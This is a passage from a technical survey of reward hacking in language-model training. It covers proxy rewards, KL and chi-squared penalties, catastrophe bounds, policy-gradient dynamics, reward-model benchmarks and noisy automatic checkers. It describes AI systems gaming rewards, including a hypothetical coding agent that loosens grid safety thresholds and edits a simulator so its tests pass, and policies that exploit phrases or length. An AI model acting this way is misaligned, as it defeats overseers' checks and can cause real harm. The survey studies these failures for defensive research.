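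The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The optimizer's direction is then within θ + φ of the true reward's, so the true reward can't fall while θ + φ is at most 90°. The optimizer should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ. In the example, θ is about 29°, so the limit for φ is about 61°. The first part of the path has φ = 0 and the second has φ = 85°, so the rule stops training at the end of the first part, where the true reward is 7.89.

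Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the decline, but it can stop too soon. If the proxy were exactly right, the method would stop at 9.53 instead of 10. It also doesn't find the best policy in the example, which is always to give a concise answer. To use the method, a developer needs an upper limit on θ, a version of the STARC distance. Measuring θ requires knowledge of the true reward, which developers don't have for language models.

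To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including gridworlds, trees and randomly connected states, and gave them random rewards. For each true reward, they made ten proxies by blending it with another random reward in different proportions. They then increased the optimization pressure by making the agent act less randomly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This share includes drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often trained reward models fail. The drops were less severe when the agents gave less weight to later rewards.

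A small change in the proxy can also have a large effect because the solid has corners. If the proxy gave long answers 8.9 instead of 10, full optimization would produce only concise answers, for a true reward of 10. If the proxy gave them 9.1, full optimization would produce only long answers, for a true reward of 6.

Greater capability can also cause sudden drops in true reward, because a more capable agent may find a strategy that a weaker one can't. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published an early study of this problem in 2022. They wrote proxies by hand for several simulated environments, and Skalse and colleagues report that optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The researchers built flawed proxies on purpose, so five in nine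 isn't a rate to expect elsewhere. But the collapses show that a smooth curve measured on weaker agents may not predict how a stronger one behaves.

Better optimization can also change behavior abruptly, even when the reward has no deliberate flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to do cartwheels under an improved training method. The robot beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

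### Correlation under the reference policy

Designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary conditions. In the earlier traffic example, a higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. But a traffic controller could also raise the average speed by holding 2 of 20 cars at an on-ramp forever so that the other 18 can go 25 meters per second instead of 20. The average would rise from 20 to 22.5, even though the two waiting cars would never arrive.

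Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to correlate with the true reward only on what the reference policy does. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. The condition covers both hand-written proxies and reward models trained on the reference policy's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward an optimized policy gains over the reference policy.

To derive such a limit, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, or the coverage coefficient minus 1. Therefore

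gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

For the spiked model from the first table, r is about 0.87. Converting back to the original units gives the following limits.

| Policy | Gain in score | χ² | Lower limit on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return C | 2.59 | 4.3 | +1.17 | +2.67 |
| Always return D | 3.59 | 99 | −4.66 | −4.33 |

The limit guarantees that returning C is an improvement, although D has the higher score.

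The guarantee is much harder to obtain when the correlation is weak. By the same inequality, the gain in the proxy cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than 95% of that maximum when r = 0.3, or more than about half of it when r = 0.87.

Small changes to the policy can still be safe. Suppose the new policy multiplies each output's original probability by 1 + λz, where z is the output's score in standard deviations above the mean and λ is positive but small enough to keep every factor positive. The average score then rises by λ standard deviations and the average true reward by rλ of its own standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two. Any positive correlation is therefore enough for a small change of this form to improve the true reward.

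For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state, which can miss large changes in the states an agent visits. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction at the start of a 100-step trip. The reference policy turns right 1% of the time, while the new policy always turns right. The action probabilities differ only at that step, so the KL divergence averages 0.046 nats per step over the trip. But the robot spends the rest of the trip in places that the reference policy rarely visits. When a language model's complete output counts as one action, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing action probabilities, so only the choice between χ² and KL remains.

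Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model trained from human feedback. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty broke the correlation and left the true reward below the reference policy's. Penalizing changes in occupancy prevented this and let the policy improve on the reference policy. In some environments, the researchers had trouble finding a penalty on action probabilities that both prevented reward hacking and allowed much improvement. Results usually depended less on the penalty's strength with χ² than with KL.

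The researchers deliberately chose proxies that optimization would exploit, so the experiments don't show how often penalties are needed. Choosing the penalty's strength is also harder in practice, because the right strength depends on r, which a developer can't calculate without measuring the true reward on some of the reference policy's behavior. The researchers also had to estimate the divergence between occupancy measures with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart, which adds another source of error.

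*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold for failure and proves, under its assumptions, that its method produces rewards whose optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is more useful when the reference policy is better.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, considers agents with almost no limit on their ability to optimize. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so the code still passes, which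 creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this loophole, but the paper argues that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

They turn this into a theorem about how much information a safe proxy must contain. In a simple case, each possible outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing which group that is, but the agent knows and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

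For the agent to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in about half of the groups. This requires about 9 bits of information per group, or about 9 billion bits in total. One comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

The general bound is

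information needed ≥ D(v, v₀) / p

Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable, and v is the lowest acceptable average reward. v₀ is slightly above the average reward from optimizing a goal unrelated to human preferences. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability v₀. As p or v₀ approaches zero, the information needed grows without limit.

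The argument also requires the starting point to be much better than the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. In this model, the danger comes from competence, which the researchers illustrate with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images may rearrange the world into something that people would hate.

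### Which premises are doubtful

The least realistic premise is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A reward model that has learned that a blackout in one city is bad will probably also give a low score to a blackout in the next city. The theorem extends to classes of outcomes with equal rewards, where knowing the value of one member reveals the value of all. In this version, p is the highest chance that the agent can reach a given class.

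They argue that p stays tiny even then, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is implausible for a broad class such as "the grid keeps running and its safety systems stay intact", because a capable agent could almost always find some way to produce one. If p is close to 1, the requirement in the simple case falls from 9 billion bits to about 9.

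However, the extended theorem assumes the boundaries of the classes are known. Recognizing an intact safety system in an unfamiliar situation may be the hardest part of the problem, and it could take far more than 9 bits. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a learned concept of safety still works in situations a very capable agent would create.

It's also unclear how much information designers can supply. Nine billion bits is only about 1.1 gigabytes, and language models learn from far more text than that before any preference training. Much of this text bears on what people value, though a lot of it is repetitive or irrelevant. But the researchers suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough guesses that depend heavily on how well the proxy can generalize.

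The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the proxy once and never changes it. In practice, developers can correct a reward model when they see a new failure, and the researchers consider continual learning of human preferences a promising alternative. Corrections work best if the first failure is recoverable. If an agent caused an irreversible blackout in its first week, developers would have little time to correct its reward model beforehand.

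The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes. It doesn't cover rewards that forbid certain actions directly, or agents that imitate people. It further assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and such a model may not maximize anything. The researchers leave open when these models are safe.

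### Why limiting capability helps

The same paper proves that even very little information about the true reward can be useful if the agent optimizes weakly enough. The optimization starts with the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, then reweights each policy's probability in proportion to exp(λ × its score), where λ is the optimization pressure. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true reward among the starting policies.

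Suppose the score of each outcome is a small fraction η of its true reward plus independent noise. The average covariance is then η times the variance of true reward among the starting policies, which is positive whenever η is above zero and some of those policies are better than others. With enough optimization pressure, however, the agent finds outcomes that score high mainly because of noise. The earlier results still predict a gain when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, but here the agent also has a vast range of outcomes to choose from, almost all of them bad.

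The theorem proves only that some proxy and some positive λ give an improvement. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't establish how large λ can safely be. A developer can limit λ without using a less capable model, because training can keep a highly capable model close to a safe set of policies. As with quantilizers, the limit makes rare good solutions harder to find.

### When a bad result counts as catastrophic

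High regret could mean either a missed opportunity or serious damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference values. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a future unrelated to human preferences. That future is the sequence of states, random or not, with the shortest description as a computer program among those independent of the true reward.

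For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

value ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, but this counts only for the smallest values of η. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an unrelated future.

In the paper's gridworld example, people have already moved the world close to a state they like and are still improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from expected improvements. An unrelated path is as likely to pass near the worst state as near the best, so the orthogonal value is 0. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

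The researchers also consider a city in the game Minecraft. Filling every cell in the world with a random block would destroy the city, but it would almost certainly not build the city its designer would hate most. The orthogonal value is therefore much lower than the baseline but much higher than the worst possible value. The researchers argue informally that any equally simple program would also produce a world without a desirable city. Someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has a very short description, but the researchers consider such languages pathological.

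This definition replaces the one in Marklund and colleagues' earlier paper, which used the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal as its low reference point. They now call that approach problematic because it depends on what such an agent would do. The information bound still uses the old reference point, so applying it to catastrophe in the new sense would require showing that pursuing an unrelated goal leads to an outcome about as bad as the orthogonal value.

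The new definition also averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose an agent in the gridworld had a 10% chance of reducing the value to 0 and a 90% chance of raising it to 9. Its expected value would be 8.1, which is above the baseline, so its performance wouldn't count as catastrophic for any η, despite the 10% chance of losing all the value.

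## How policy-gradient training weights different errors

Most of the bounds so far assume an optimizer that maximizes the reward model's score within its constraints. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps, and they stop well before the score reaches its maximum. In this kind of training, a large error may have no effect while a moderate one holds the policy back for most of training. An error's effect depends largely on how likely the policy already is to produce the outputs that the reward model gets wrong.

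### Probability times advantage

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option, and an option's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Suppose for simplicity that every complete output has its own logit. Raising the logit of output y by a small amount δ adds δ × π(y) × (1 − π(y)) to its probability and takes δ × π(y) × π(z) from every other output z. The average score therefore changes by

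δ × π(y) × (r̂(y) − average score)

The difference in brackets is the output's advantage. A policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average score, which is the output's current probability times its advantage.

The example below has three outputs. Its rewards and most of its starting probabilities come from an experiment by Shang and colleagues, who split the probability of a bad output among three outputs. The reward model is exact, and the average score starts at zero.

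| Output | Starting probability | True reward and score | Advantage | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |

The mediocre output has a smaller advantage than the best one, but it affects the policy update eight times as much because the policy produces it ten times as often.

### Errors that hardly matter

An output with a negative advantage generally loses probability, whatever its exact score. If the reward model gave the bad output −0.5 instead of −1, the average score would start at 0.225 and the pull on the bad output would still be −0.33. Shang and colleagues therefore call an error benign if the output's score stays below the policy's initial average. With exact gradients the average score never falls during training, so the output's advantage stays negative. The exception is an error that puts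 the best output's score below the average, because training then moves the policy away from that output.

Errors on very improbable outputs are also mostly benign. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one output in 10,000, a maximizer returns only overrated outputs. But if the overrated set were a single output, its initial pull under policy-gradient training would be only 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005. Shang and colleagues prove that rare outputs have little influence even with exact gradients, which account for every output, so the result doesn't depend on a training run rarely sampling them.

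Their guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. Let T be the number of steps times the learning rate, and Δ the largest error on the outputs that r̂ gets wrong. With a separate logit for each output, training on r̂ and training on the true reward give policies within ε of each other up to time T if those outputs have a total initial probability of at most

2ε / (Δ × e^(10T))

Here ε limits the difference in the probability of any event. With Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the allowed probability is about one in 2.2 million for T = 1 and one in 50 billion for T = 2. For T = 13 it is below 10^−58, so the theorem is useful only for very short runs. Rare errors can stay harmless for much longer than the theorem guarantees, since a constant pull of 0.00005 would take 20,000 units of time to raise a logit by 1.

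Real language models don't have a separate logit for each output, so training on one output also changes the probability of similar ones. The theory represents this by giving each output a list of features. The change in an output's logit then includes a contribution from every other output, in proportion to how similar their features are. A rare overrated output can therefore become common because ordinary outputs that resemble it score well. For example, if slightly long answers have a positive advantage, training on them may also make extremely long answers more likely. This is a plausible way for rare, initially harmless errors to cause the declines in true reward that experimenters see after long training.

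### Stalling on a mediocre output

The three-output policy takes a long time to find the best output even though its reward model is exact. The table compares it with a policy whose reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps.

| Time | Best output, exact scores | Mediocre output, exact scores | Best output, mediocre one underrated |
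|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 84% | 8% |
| 24 | 1.7% | 97% | 98% |
| 96 | 1.1% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 570 | 90% | 10% | 99.9% |

With exact scores, the mediocre output soon dominates because its initial pull is strong, and the average score rises to nearly 0.8. The best output's advantage falls from 1 to about 0.2 and its probability drops to 1.1%, so its pull is only about 0.002. When the reward model underrates the mediocre output, the average score starts at −0.9 and only the best output has a positive advantage. The policy then gives the best output 90% probability after about 13 units of time, compared with 570 under exact scores.

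By the usual measures, the second reward model is much worse, because it is wrong by 1.8 on an output that the policy initially produces half the time. Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial, but the benefit appears only after about time 10. Before then, the policy trained on exact scores earns more true reward, because it quickly replaces bad outputs with mediocre ones.

Shang and colleagues prove that the gap in training time can be arbitrarily large. As the best output's initial probability p shrinks, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with exact scores, but at most as fast as 1/p when the reward model gives the mediocre output the minimum score. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only as p^(−1/13), so a tenfold increase requires dividing p by 10^13. With the rewards in the example, the proof also requires p to be below about one in a million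 and bad outputs to start with between 4% and 8% of the probability. The example stalls despite being far outside this range, so these conditions aren't necessary for a stall.

Similarity between the mediocre output and the best one can shorten or lengthen the stall. If training toward the mediocre output pushes the policy away from the best one, the stall lengthens and the policy may never reach the best output. But a proof with one small gap has a lot in common with a complete proof, so rewarding it can help the policy learn to write complete ones. When the two outputs are similar enough, underrating the mediocre one can prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

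### Overrated outputs that never become the optimum

Now suppose the middle output is really worth −1, so the reward model's score of 0.8 is wrong. Training follows the same path as in the exact-score columns, but the policy spends hundreds of units of time on a bad output. Its average true reward falls from −0.90 at the start to −0.98 at time 96.

The best output has the highest score throughout, so a full maximizer would have no regret, and best-of-100 would return the best output 99% of the time. The error does harm because of how the policy learns, so checking whether any bad output outranks the best one would not detect it. A bad output that does outrank the best one is the more familiar danger, because training may eventually settle on it. Partial credit for half-right answers can cause a similar stall.

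These results come from a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and a policy whose logits are a linear function of fixed features. Shang and colleagues saw the same stalls in small experiments with sampled gradients. For a language model, nobody can list all the outputs with their probabilities and true rewards, so a developer usually can't tell which errors are beneficial. Deliberately underrating decent answers would be risky because it helps only if the policy can find better ones.

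### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Policy-gradient training also slows down when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to produce, because every advantage is then close to zero. The reward variance, which is the average squared advantage over the policy's own outputs, measures how much these scores differ.

A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly and still have low reward variance under the policy, for example if it scores all the policy's usual answers between 0.50 and 0.51 and uses the rest of its range only for answers the policy almost never gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the training time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this lower bound ten times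 as large. The theorem covers language models that generate one token at a time, with or without a KL penalty.

For a simpler policy, with a separate logit for each output, the paper proves that policy-gradient training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than everything else and ranks nearly all the other pairs wrongly. Nobody would build such a reward model, but the example rules out any general guarantee based on accuracy alone. Another theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical outputs well and another's poorly. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

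The researchers tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from a standard dataset, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. After rescaling all the models to a common range, they measured the following.

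| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, a learned reward model raised the gold score more than the gold reward model did. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

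The negative correlations are based on only a few reward models and depend heavily on the compressed one, which the researchers included to make this point. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the gold score levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold score.

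Variance at the start of training can also be a misleading guide to training speed. In the three-output example, it is 0.82 with exact scores and 0.19 when the mediocre output is underrated, yet training with exact scores takes about 45 times as long. With exact scores, the variance falls once the policy settles on the mediocre output, and is about 0.01 at time 96.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

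In principle, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark should predict best-of-N results better than it predicts results after training, and the evidence mostly supports this. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that scored higher on its test gave better best-of-N results in mathematics and code. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among leading reward models, scores on the original RewardBench had become negatively correlated with results after training.

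Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison in *RewardBench 2*. Most questions in their benchmark ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven tasks. They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

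| Reward models used for PPO | Benchmark score | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, with similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three of the same kind with low scores | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on a different model, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
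| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also had the highest best-of-16 performance, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. Without the three low scorers, benchmark score correlates at about 0.66 with best-of-16 performance and −0.72 with performance after PPO. The reward models that didn't match the policy cause most of the negative correlation. Among the nine that did match, the correlation with PPO performance is about −0.26, but their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, so a benchmark has little variation to predict.

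A very low score was still a useful warning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the leading reward model directly. They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any decline later in training. Their experiments don't show why a reward model from another family works so poorly. The theorem about different starting policies makes this result unsurprising, but they didn't test whether reward variance was the cause.

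*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy trained on the smallest reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest.

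A reward model can also give the right verdict for a bad reason, which accuracy does not measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when the researchers used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

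The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. RRM-32B's reasons didn't match for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a judge correctly chooses a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but chooses it for its bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could raise its score by adding bullet points to everything.

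The judges' accuracy on the three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance after training. A score that also required the judges' reasons to match reference explanations had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations rest on a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons. On one benchmark, the judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations and also checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. Training judges to match these explanations did improve the resulting policies. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the average test score was 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts.

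Tests designed for a particular use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. But even a test on the policy's own outputs goes out of date as the policy changes. In a small two-dimensional problem, Ackermann and colleagues found that a reward model that accurately ranked the initial policy's outputs soon became much less accurate on the current policy's outputs.

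### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a ranking error if the worse output scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training is unlikely to move the policy toward such an output. The measure therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. They estimate the policy's average from ten samples, and calculating the measure takes little compute compared with a training run.

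They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models and measured the gains with ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the ranking of these gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs, which the theory also suggests, didn't consistently help.

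One small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much the adjusted measure can miss.

| Policy before training | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Gain in gold score | Gain with the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82.8% | 89.2% | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 82.8% | 85.0% | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 82.8% | 85.4% | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
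| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 82.8% | 83.2% | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

The same reward model gave the best result of all 13 for OLMo and by far the worst for the smaller Llama model. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for both. For the smaller Llama model, that accuracy also equaled that of a much larger reward model, which produced a gain of 0.389. A developer could not have predicted the collapse from either measure.

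The adjustment changed hardly any of the accuracies for the Qwen base model. This is probably because the model had no instruction training, so its own answers scored so low that even the worse outputs in the dataset were above its average.

The choice of test prompts mattered more than the adjustment. When Shang and colleagues computed the same measures on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the measures correlated negatively with the gain in gold score, and choosing a reward model by its accuracy led to a much larger loss in gold score. They suggest that rankings may also contain too little information for any accuracy measure to be reliable.

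## False acceptances and false rejections by automatic checkers

In much current training of language models, a program rather than a learned reward model scores each answer. The program compares the answer with an answer key or runs it against a test suite, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker can still be wrong. A string comparison may reject "0.5" because the key lists "1/2", and faulty code may pass because no test covers the bug.

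When a checker gives only two possible rewards, two rates describe its error. Let t be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has t = 1 and f = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors, which include these measurements on mathematics problems.

| Checker | t | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|
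| Rule-based answer checker | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The last row comes from a different test, in which researchers made wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so its f may not hold for a policy's own mistakes. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong code. In one audit, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. This is the share of tasks with a loophole, which can be much higher than f.

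### Errors spread evenly over answers

Suppose the chance of acceptance depends only on whether an answer is correct. For a policy with accuracy p, the expected score is

pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

A correct answer then has an average advantage of (t − f)(1 − p), and a wrong one has −(t − f)p. These are the advantages under a perfect checker, multiplied by t − f. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the training signal is 90% as large but points in the same direction. The signal disappears if t equals f, and if t is below f, training favors wrong answers.

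Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. The average gap between correct and wrong answers becomes

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

where q = f + (t − f)p is the share of answers that the checker accepts. They conclude that noise slows training but doesn't change the final accuracy, provided that t exceeds f and there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the weaker signal balances it sooner, so noise lowers the final accuracy too.

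They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| t | f | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

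The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Overlong answers, which automatically scored zero, may have contributed to the collapse in the last row. Training lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%.

The two rows with t − f = 0.3 differ because of the standard deviation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, learning is 2.3 times as fast under the formula with the checker that rejects 70% of correct answers as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. Above 50% accuracy, learning is faster with the second checker. False acceptances therefore slow learning more than false rejections do on problems that a policy usually gets wrong.

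### Noise on single answers and on whole groups

Two kinds of noise with the same t and f can have different effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. In some runs they occasionally reversed the test results for a whole group of programs at once, and in others they reversed results separately for each program or test.

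| Noise during training | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% of programs reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 0.854 |

Before training, the score was 0.487. All three kinds of noise shrink the expected difference in score between a good and a bad program to 80% of its noise-free value. But if all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group's scores leaves them equal, so the policy doesn't change. Reversing each program's score separately gives at least one of the eight a wrong score 57% of the time, and GRPO then treats that program as much worse than the others. These false signals cancel on average but make training noisier.

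Reversing 30% of groups lowered the score by only about 2 points late in training, while reversing 40% lowered it much more. Each noisy setting had between two and six runs, so small differences mean little.

Tolerance also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although t − f, the rate of accepting correct answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones, was still 0.4.

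In all these experiments, the wrong verdicts were chosen at random. When a language model replaces the unit tests as judge, its errors depend on the program. In single runs by Plesner and colleagues, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula f + (t − f)p treats f as a constant. If wrong acceptances cluster on one kind of answer, f depends on how often the policy produces that kind, and training can raise the score by raising f instead of p.

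Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer containing a certain phrase 20% of the time, and another wrong answer 70% of the time. The checker accepts correct answers and anything with the phrase. It therefore accepts all correct answers (t = 1) and 22% of wrong ones (f = 0.2/0.9 = 0.22), so t − f is 0.78. Even with this large gap, policy-gradient training initially reinforces the phrase twice as strongly as correct answers, because both have the same advantage and the policy produces the phrase twice as often. As other wrong answers disappear, f rises toward 1 and t − f falls toward zero, even though the checker hasn't changed.

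Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew every correct answer, so they could add one error at a time to a perfect checker. The table shows accuracy after 500 training steps.

| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
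| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
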